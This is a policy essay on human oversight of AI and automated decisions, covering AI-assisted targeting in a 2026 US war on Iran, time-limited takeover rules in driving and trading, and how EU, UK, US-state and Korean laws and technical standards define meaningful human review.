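The civilian toll is very high, but how much of it AI caused is unknown. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites Dorsey's estimate that only around 90% of the targets the systems identified were legitimate. It also cites a Guardian investigation that used the Israeli military's own data to put the civilian share of deaths at 83%, a figure the military disputes. The 83% figure covers the whole war, so it can't show how many people died because of a machine's recommendation.

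By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials said they relied on Maven to identify priority targets and choose weapons. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions and that AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told senators that humans make the decisions. Neither statement gives a time for human review. Legal experts told CNN that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where AI may be used in the process leading to them (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

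On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the US database still listed it as military. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, cites anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They said that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes, and that some staff relied on it too much, expecting it to flag out-of-date intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

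Accounts of AI's role in the strike conflict. Küsters and Conradie consider it increasingly certain that Claude, Anthropic's language model, identified the school as a target from within Maven. Albergotti's sources blame the human analysts who missed the site's change of use, and argue that software comparing satellite images might have caught it. In the Los Angeles Times account, which doesn't fully match either version, people entered and kept the wrong classification, the site then came out of Maven as a recommended first-day target, and people approved it. Until the Pentagon publishes its inquiry, this is the best-supported version, though it rests largely on unnamed officials. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to delay publication.

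The school could have been checked well before the attack, so nobody had to judge it in 86 seconds. Satellite images showed walls separating it from the base by 2017, and an analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Officials said the order for an overwhelming first day then left less time for the final checks. Hegseth had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and it did not review the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials did not know whether one would have caught the mistake.

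UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The finding is not binding, and the US has not publicly accepted responsibility.

### Two civilian rules that set times

Civilian regulators have written into law how long a machine must wait for a person to respond. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes on a motorway while the driver attends to something else. It first applied in 2021, with a speed limit of 60 km/h, later raised to 130 km/h. When the system reaches the edge of what it can handle, it must prompt the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin a "minimal risk manoeuvre", braking gently to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the prompt, but it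 may begin at once if there is a severe fault.

At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, and needs about 160 more to stop at 4 metres per second squared, the gentlest braking limit the regulation sets. The car has to drive safely over that whole distance and brake or swerve by itself if a crash is imminent, so the carmaker can't count on the driver as the emergency backup. The car must also monitor whether the driver is available and record its requests to the driver, which gives investigators evidence.

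Ten seconds may still be too short for a driver to regain full control. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. The rule is safest when the driver initially has little to do beyond holding the lane.

Algorithmic trading is too fast for anyone to approve each order. Rules under MiFID II, the EU's directive on financial markets, have applied since 2018 to firms that trade this way. Firms must automatically block orders that fall outside set limits on price, value or volume before they reach the market. The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts appearing within five seconds of the event that triggers them. A firm also needs a kill function to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses.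 Compliance staff must at all times be able to contact whoever has access to it.

The failure at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, on 1 August 2012 shows why a firm needs such a function. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and old code there began sending orders continuously. In 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the firm made more than four million trades, and it lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had set these up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made the problem worse. The commission fined Knight $12 million.

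The time-budget formula fits this case if a loss limit replaces the moment of impact. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so a loss limit of $20 million would have given it about two minutes. If the alert took five seconds and cancelling the orders took another five, a person would have had about 110 seconds to act. Nobody was likely to diagnose the fault in that time, so the person on duty would have needed the authority to stop trading before anyone understood the problem. Even then, a kill function leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought.

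### When the budget is too small

If people need more time than the budget leaves, a drafter can change the system, its use or the number of people.

| Choice | Cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Move judgement earlier, through operating limits | People must foresee the conditions, and the system misses cases outside the limits | Crews widen the limits during an operation |
| Slow the system | Lost speed, and sometimes a lost target or trade | Managers fill the extra time with more cases |
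| Default to a safe state | Unnecessary stops | Staff switch the default off because it triggers too often |
| Add staff | Pay, training and coordination | Second reviewers never disagree with the first |
| Narrow the permitted use | Lost benefits in the excluded cases | Exceptions become routine |
| Forbid the use | All of the benefit, possibly to an enemy's advantage | Staff keep using the system under another name |

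Extra staff help when there are many tracks to assess, but not with a single fast threat, because two people looking at one missile still have 19 seconds. Decisions made beforehand can help a crew more. The British investigators wanted tighter criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. But making decisions earlier achieves little if commanders or legislators shorten that earlier stage too, for instance by cutting the legal review of new weapons.

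A safe default exists only in some settings. A car can stop and a trading firm can cancel its orders, but for an air-defence battery, holding fire is safe if the track is an aircraft and deadly if it is a missile. A planner considering a strike on a building that has stood for years can nearly always postpone it. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) proposes a default for whole campaigns, with a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm, and criticises the Pentagon for having no such rule.

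The US Air Force tried something close to a ban in 2003. After a Patriot missile shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation, so, as Hawley puts it, the decision took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, no more missiles came.

### Whether delay also kills

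Armed forces reply that taking time for human review can lead to deaths. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) say that a Patriot crew's failure to launch could mean thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft could mean fewer than ten. If the figures are 1,000 and 10, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the track is a real missile exceeds about 1%. These numbers were not absurd to coalition commanders in 2003, who feared chemical warheads. If the warhead would kill ten people, the threshold rises to 50%.

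That calculation assumes that the crew learns nothing by waiting. The crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have learned that their target was not a missile. Until the last moment at which an interceptor can still succeed, waiting has little downside except losing the chance of a second shot if the first one misses. Waiting past that moment can be fatal, so a crew needs to see how much time is left. A display that counts down to the last useful launch would address the military's objection better than training crews to engage early.

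Faster information can also save lives without taking time from human judgement. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force officer, reports a general's claim that AI cut the time needed to send threat intelligence to American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Sending warnings faster does not require anyone to approve a strike faster. A false warning wastes some of a pilot's fuel and attention, which is less serious than a strike on the wrong target because the strike cannot be undone.

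On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait, the deadliest attack on American soldiers in the war. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, the drone went undetected, and a surviving officer alleges that the post had no dedicated protection against drones. The attack is a poor example of slow human review, because there was no launch to approve. Better detection would have given the crew time to decide.

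People in a hurry also mistakenly kill or endanger their own side. The next day, a Kuwaiti pilot on high alert during a drone attack mistook three American F-15s for enemy aircraft and shot them all down, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*. All six crew members ejected safely. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reported that an American F-16 pilot had to eject on 4 December after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. Neither account attributes either incident to AI.

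For strikes on an enemy's territory, the strength of the military's argument depends on the target. A mobile missile launcher may drive away or fire within minutes, so a long review could lead to deaths where its missiles land. Pentagon planners also wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which is a reason to hit many sites at once. But that doesn't explain why any particular building had to be on the first day's list before someone had checked a recent photograph of it. Steven Feldstein, a former US official interviewed in O'Connor's (2026) *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with military victory. Nine months after the opening strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces. Nobody can know what a slower campaign would have achieved, but the fast one has not brought the quick victory that might have justified its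 risks.

A rule could therefore set different minimum review times for fixed sites, targets that can move and incoming missiles. Where there is almost no time for review, it could set operating limits instead. A commander who wanted to take less than the minimum time would have to record the deadline that justified it, such as when a launcher was likely to move, so an investigator could later check whether the deadline was real.

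## Civilian legal duties of human oversight

Few civilian laws specify a time in seconds for human judgement, as the rules on automated driving do. General laws on AI mostly either list what an overseer must be able to do or restrict decisions in which no person takes a real part. The EU's 2024 AI Act has the most detailed list of these abilities, but its oversight duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. EU data protection law has restricted decisions made without real human involvement since 2018.

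### What the AI Act requires of providers

The AI Act's oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone uses that the Act lists in an annex, including recruitment, credit scoring, border control and the courts. The second is AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The bank's software belongs to the first group because it assesses people's creditworthiness.

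Having an officer make the final decision probably wouldn't change the system's high-risk classification. Under the European Commission's draft guidance on recruitment systems, it matters how much a system influences the decision, and having a person formally decide at the end does not necessarily take it out of the high-risk group, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system and places it on the market, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended to July 2026.

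The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both. A provider could therefore meet much of its duty through its instructions, for instance by telling banks to have a trained person review every refusal. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and the provider need only build them in where technically feasible.

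Article 14 then lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies each to the bank and gives an example of how the bank could comply only superficially.

| Overseers must be able to | At the bank | Going through the motions |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot malfunctions | Officers know which income statements the software tends to misread | A manual that officers have no time to open |
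| Remain aware of automation bias | Officers know they tend to accept whatever the software recommends | One slide in an induction course |
| Interpret the output correctly | Officers can compare the reasons for a score with the file | Reasons too general to check |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Officers can approve a loan against the score | An override that managers discourage |
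| Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Staff can switch the software off and process applications by hand | A stop button with nobody trained to take over |

The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five because awareness of the bias does little to protect people from it. A provider could satisfy this clause with a warning, but a warning made no difference in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

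Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. An inspector can check compliance with this rule, and it ought to help. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 40% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 16%. In practice, two people comparing the same photographs will tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The Act also requires these systems to log who verified each match, which it does not require for credit scoring.

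The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. A government that uses the exception loses the second check in work such as policing, where officers in Green's London example accepted far too many matches.

### What it requires of deployers

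Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, known as the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the bank wrote its own software, it would be both provider and deployer and would have both sets of duties.

"Authority" requires more than an override button on the screen. If an officer needs a manager's consent to approve a loan against the score, the bank has arguably given the task to someone without the necessary authority. "Support" could include enough time, but the article doesn't say so, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. An officer who clears 200 files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, and no clause limits the number of files.

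Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Banks meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. Whether anyone looks for a pattern of bad refusals may therefore depend more on banking supervisors than on the AI Act. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, will also police AI in regulated financial services, according to Legal 500's recruitment article.

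The deployer must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Those logs may record the score and the time but not how long the officer read the file or why the officer agreed. The Act also requires certain deployers, including lenders that use credit scoring, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and to describe how they will carry out human oversight. A regulator can read this written plan, but it doesn't show which errors the officers catch.

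Police who search recorded footage for a suspect's face must also get authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They do not need authorisation to make an initial identification based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output.

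A provider or deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, and the 2026 amendments extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would therefore face at most €3 million. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities, so a welfare office may not face the same penalty as a bank for breaching the same duty.

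### The military and national security exclusion

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, this is because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and because public international law governs military activity and is therefore the more suitable framework for the use of lethal force.

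The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army's image-recognition software is later sold to a police force for ordinary investigations, the Act covers that use. But national security is hard to separate from public security, which includes most policing. Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, predicts legal uncertainty and suggests that a future court ruling could narrow the exclusion. In the meantime, an interior ministry may avoid the oversight duties by calling a surveillance system a national security tool, at least until someone challenges the label.

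### Why the duties don't apply yet

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

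The legislators gave practical reasons for the delay. Technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were all behind schedule. The legislators thought that starting on time would have raised companies' costs by more than was justified.

Those reasons explain the delay to Article 14 better than the delay to Article 26. A provider may want a standard before it redesigns a product, but a bank doesn't need one to train its loan officers and give them the authority to disagree. The counter-argument is that deployers need the provider's instructions to know which oversight measures to carry out.

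The EU's data protection bodies objected in January 2026, before the regulation was final. eucrim's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* reports that they accepted that implementation was difficult but warned that postponement could weaken the protection of fundamental rights while AI was changing quickly. According to Reed Smith's summary, they also doubted whether a movable deadline was compatible with legal certainty. Lawmakers addressed that last concern. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards appear.

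The bodies also opposed exempting systems already on the market, but lost. If a provider lawfully places a high-risk system on the market before the new start date, the duties apply only after a significant change to its design. The exemption covers every later copy of the same type and model. A bank could install an existing scoring product in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 as long as the design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

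This gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid redesigning the product afterwards, even where a redesign would make oversight easier. They will probably also dispute whether retraining a model counts as a change of design. Retraining can matter more to an overseer than a new screen, since it may change which errors the software makes.

The amending regulation also softened a duty, in force since February 2025, to ensure that staff understand AI well enough for their work. Organisations must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any level of it. The data protection bodies had asked legislators to keep the stronger version. Legal 500's November 2026 recruitment article still tells employers to ensure adequate AI literacy, which is good advice but stricter than the amended text. The separate duty to appoint competent and trained overseers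 for high-risk systems will still apply from the new dates.

For AI in regulated products, oversight rules may come from laws other than the AI Act. The Commission can limit Article 14 and neighbouring requirements for products whose own safety legislation protects people at least as well. AI in machinery has already moved to this approach, and the Commission must write matching requirements that apply by August 2028.

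### Decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An automated loan refusal is one example. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person get human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

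Green objected that an organisation can escape this kind of rule by adding an employee who clicks "confirm". European data protection authorities had anticipated this in guidance from 2018, which counts a person's involvement only if that person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The guidance is useful, but to apply it a regulator has to investigate what the employee does inside the organisation.

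The EU Court of Justice took another approach to token reviewers in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to lenders. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

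The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. One reason was that SCHUFA's argument would have left a gap in the law, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency would have owed no explanation under Article 22. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person doesn't invoke it.

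The ruling's test is how much the machine influences the decision, rather than whether a person was present. If the officers in the bank example accept nearly every score from an outside agency, a regulator has good evidence that they draw strongly on the scores, even if the scores are always right. An agreement rate can't show whether officers are rubber-stamping, but it can show that the score in effect settles the outcome, which is what matters if the rule is meant to give the applicant a hearing. The Court did not set a threshold for "strongly", so it is arguable whether officers who overturn one score in ten still draw strongly on the scores.

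In February 2025 the Court added, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the automated system applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrets must let a regulator or court weigh the claim.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would have made the contract exception much easier to use. National governments seem to have resisted. A draft of their common position from early 2026 left out the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi, which welcomed the omission.

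The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations will start once the European Parliament has settled its own position. The newspaper's list of GDPR changes doesn't include Article 22, which for now stands as the Court has interpreted it.

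### How Britain and California define human involvement

Britain inherited Article 22 and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations that specify what does or doesn't qualify.

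Britain also relaxed the rule that the test triggers. A company may fully automate a decision unless it relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The company must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British bank could therefore let software refuse loans without a loan officer and involve trained staff only when applicants complain.

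Human review after an objection may serve some applicants better than a hurried review of every file, because the reviewer starts with a specific complaint and has a reason to doubt the software. It does nothing for applicants who don't know they can object or don't realize the refusal was a mistake.

California's privacy regulator has written the most specific definition of human involvement. Its rules on automated decision-making technology, whose main duties apply from 1 January 2027, cover significant decisions about people's jobs, housing, education, healthcare and finances. A company falls outside the rules if a person is involved in the decision. To count as involved, the person must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to decide, must review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision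 based on that analysis.

An investigator could test the first condition by asking a recruiter to explain a candidate's score. Records of which documents the recruiter opened would help test the second. If a recruiter rejected 300 candidates in an hour, at 12 seconds each, the company would struggle to show that the recruiter had analysed any of them.

A company without such a person must tell people before it uses the technology, explain its use on request and generally let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially helps a person decide, but in 2025 the regulator narrowed it to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A Californian company would probably fall outside the rules if its recruiter analysed each file but nearly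 always followed the score. An EU court might apply its SCHUFA reasoning to the same practice and find that the score was the decision. California also exempts information covered by federal financial privacy law, which puts much of a bank's loan file outside its rules.

### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in 2024. As passed, it requires a company that uses AI as a substantial factor in a consequential decision, such as one about a loan, a job or a home, to offer the person an appeal if the outcome is adverse. The appeal must allow for human review if technically feasible, unless offering an appeal would be against the person's interests, for instance because a delay could endanger life. The duty does not require a person to be involved before the decision.

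Governor Jared Polis signed the law while urging legislators to improve it, and in 2025 they postponed its start from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026. Employers and lenders should check for later amendments before relying on the 2024 wording.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies that develop "high-impact" AI or offer services based on it to arrange human management and supervision, and to keep documents showing this. High-impact uses include loan screening, hiring, healthcare and energy supply. Like the EU, South Korea exempts systems used solely for defence or national security.

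South Korea's law differs most from the EU's in its penalties. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and a company that neglects supervision can be fined only after ignoring an order to correct the problem. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Because the penalty is so small, compliance depends mostly on companies' concern for their reputation, or on the order itself, which can require a company to suspend a service.

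### The laws compared

| Law | Duty-holder | Trigger | Content | Evidence | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Placing a high-risk system on the market | Design that lets people oversee, override and stop it | Technical documentation and conformity assessment | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Using a high-risk system | Competent, trained, authorised and supported overseers | System logs for at least six months | The same |
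| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation controlling the data | A significant decision made solely by machine | Prohibition with exceptions, usually with human intervention on request | Must be able to show compliance | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| UK, 2025 Act | Organisation controlling the data | No meaningful human involvement in a significant decision | Notice, comment, human intervention and challenge | Must be able to show compliance | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
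| California rules | Larger businesses | Technology replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal | Risk assessment | About $8,000 for each intentional violation |
| Colorado, 2024 text | Company using the system | AI is a substantial factor in an adverse decision | Appeal with human review if feasible | Yearly impact assessment | $20,000 per violation |
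| South Korea | Company providing the AI or a service based on it | High-impact use | Human management and supervision | Documents showing the measures taken | 30 million won, after an ignored order |

### Possible oversight and working oversight

All seven rows list a duty-holder and a penalty, but none sets a minimum standard of performance for the overseer. Suppose the bank does everything in Articles 14 and 26. Its officers have a manual, a briefing on automation bias, reasons on screen, an override and the authority to use it. A tester then plants 29 wrong refusals, and the officers catch 11. The bank has broken no specific clause, because the law requires only that the provider make oversight possible and that the bank appoint suitable people.

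A regulator could still try to build a case on Article 14, which requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" and defines the aim as preventing or minimising risk. The Act's rule on risk management also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and a regulator could argue that these should cover the overseer as well as the software. The regulator could also argue that officers with 2.4 minutes for each file lack the "necessary support".

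These readings are reasonable, but no court has confirmed them, and the bank's lawyers would reply that a duty to enable people is not a duty to guarantee results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that it is still hard to define effective oversight, or how well an overseer must understand a system's limits, and predicts that compliance tests will be complex.

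The legislators had good reason not to set a detection rate in the Act, because no single rate would suit exam marking, border checks and surgical robots. They left the detail to harmonised standards and to guidelines that the Commission must write on both articles. EU trading law could require an alert within five seconds because it regulates one activity. A general law can still require each organisation to measure how well its own overseers perform, without setting the figure.

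The laws on automated decisions have a different weakness. Under the EU's data protection law and the laws of Britain and California, the restrictions don't apply when a human is involved in the decision. If the reviewer merely rubber-stamps the files, the organisation has broken the rules on automated decisions, but it has no separate duty to make the review effective. A reviewer who reads every file carefully and misses most of the errors would satisfy even California's definition of human involvement.

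Adding one sentence to Article 26 would partly close the gap: "Deployers shall measure, at least once a year and after any significant change to the system, how many of its wrong outputs their overseers detect and how many correct outputs they overturn, and shall keep the results for the market surveillance authority." An authority with these figures from 20 banks could see which banks' oversight worked and would have a basis for setting a minimum later. Banks would be tempted to plant easy errors, so the authority would have to choose the test files or draw them at random from past mistakes.

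## Standards and certification

The AI Act leaves much of what effective oversight means in practice to technical standards, which are not binding on their own. A legislature can write a standard into law, or keep it voluntary and presume that anyone who follows it complies with the law (a presumption of conformity). A certifier can refuse to approve a product whose maker has neither followed the standard nor done something equally good, and a buyer can require the standard in a contract.

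The AI Act uses the presumption. If the company that supplies the bank's software follows an oversight standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, a regulator who thinks officers can't oversee the software properly has to overcome the presumption. A supplier that ignored the standard would have to prove compliance by its own means, and few will want to. Providers of biometric identification have a further incentive to follow the cited standards. If they apply them in full, they may assess their own conformity, but otherwise they must go to an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Providers of credit-scoring software assess themselves either way.

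The presumption of conformity covers only the provider. The European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies ties it to Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which concern the system itself, and not to Article 26, which concerns the organisation that uses the system. A bank could therefore buy software built to the oversight standard and give each officer 200 files a day without departing from any standard.

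### The European draft on human oversight

CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, write the AI Act's standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. The standards were due in August 2025, according to Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on the subject. The first, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it covers providers' quality management systems in any sector. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it.

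The oversight standard is still a draft. It began as part of a document that also covered logging and transparency. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia closed comments on that document in November 2024, and the committee has since split it. SIST's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the Slovenian edition of Part 1, covers only logging. Part 3 covers human oversight, and the German standards body took comments on it from 7 August to 7 October 2026.

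The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) goes beyond Article 14 in several places. The Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, while the draft has a separate clause on testing for it. The draft also has clauses on how quickly people must react, on overload, and on what to do when real-time human intervention is technically impossible. The table pairs some of the headings with examples of suitable measurements, which do not come from the draft.

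| Clause in the draft | What a tester could measure |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | Time officers need to spot a wrong refusal, against the time before the letter goes out |
| Overload and conflict | Share of planted errors caught at 50, 100 and 200 files a day |
| Testing for automation bias | How often officers accept a wrong refusal that colleagues without the software reject |
| Reverse | Time and steps needed to undo a refusal the applicant has already received |
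| Safe state transition | Time to move to manual processing, and applications lost on the way |
| Reviewer independence, for biometric systems | How often two reviewers confirm the same false match |

The last clause could strengthen the Act's two-person rule. If the two reviewers used separate screens, or the second didn't know what the first had decided, they would be less likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

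Like the Act, the standard covers too many uses to set one detection rate, so it will probably let each provider choose its own pass marks. That would still improve on Article 14 if providers had to record those marks before the test and keep the results. If the final text requires only a documented "consideration" of overload, it would add little.

According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the draft logging standard covers the events that deployers need for monitoring. The draft would improve on the Act's logging duty if those events included the time spent on a file and the reason for a decision.

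CEN and CENELEC have tried to make up for the delay by shortening the procedure. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows the committee to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry goes well, and to deal with the comments in the next version. If it does this with Part 3, a flaw reported in September 2026 could still be in the text the Commission cites. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

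The timing is still tight. The quality management standard took about a year from public enquiry to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the oversight standard in the summer of 2027, a few months before the duties begin on 2 December. WITNESS's *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for the remaining standards, which would leave providers more time. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to human oversight.

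### International and military standards

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published a separate technical specification on controllability, ISO/IEC TS 8200, in 2024. It covers how an operator can observe a system's state, how control passes from machine to operator, what resources the transfer uses and how to test it. This is close to what the driver of an automated car or an air-defence crew needs. But the specification defines a controllable system as one in which a human "or another external agent" can intervene, so a system that only another machine can stop would qualify.

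ISO/IEC 42105, a companion guidance document on human oversight, extends that specification to all types of organisation and the whole life of a system, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 42105*. As guidance, it sets no requirements that a company could fail to meet. The German comment period on the draft closed in February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

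A company can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI, but the certificate covers the company's procedures. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's oversight requirements to checks an assessor could carry out. For 42001, the assessor would check that the organisation has defined and documented its oversight arrangements. Other checks confirm that an operator can take control at any time and that the system records its actions. The bank in the earlier example could pass all three checks, even though its officers caught 11 of 29 planted errors.

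Armed forces have had human-engineering standards for decades. The US Department of Defense's MIL-STD-1472 gives design criteria for controls, displays, warnings, labels and workspaces, and Britain's Def Stan 00-251 covers how suppliers should take account of users' abilities throughout a defence project. Both bind a supplier when a contract cites them. Testers can easily check many of the American criteria, such as the height of the letters on a display or the force needed to press a button. It is harder to write a measurable criterion for whether an operator will doubt an incorrect track on the display, and crews can learn to ignore warnings that are easy to read.

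### Medical devices

Medical regulators already review evidence about users as part of approval. The relevant international standard, IEC 62366-1, sets out a process for designing devices that people can use safely. For example, the manufacturer of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein, first describes who will use the pump and where, such as nurses on a noisy ward at night. It then looks for ways the controls could lead to harm, such as a nurse entering 50 instead of the prescribed 5.0, and writes scenarios in which that could happen. It selects some of these scenarios, usually the most dangerous, for final testing.

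The manufacturer then designs the controls and tests prototypes with users as often as necessary, which is called formative evaluation. It might find that nurses overlook the decimal point and add a screen that asks them to confirm unusually high doses. In the final, "summative" evaluation, people who resemble the real users carry out the selected scenarios with the finished design. ISO 9241-210, the general standard, has the same cycle, but IEC 62366-1 connects it to a list of specific harms.

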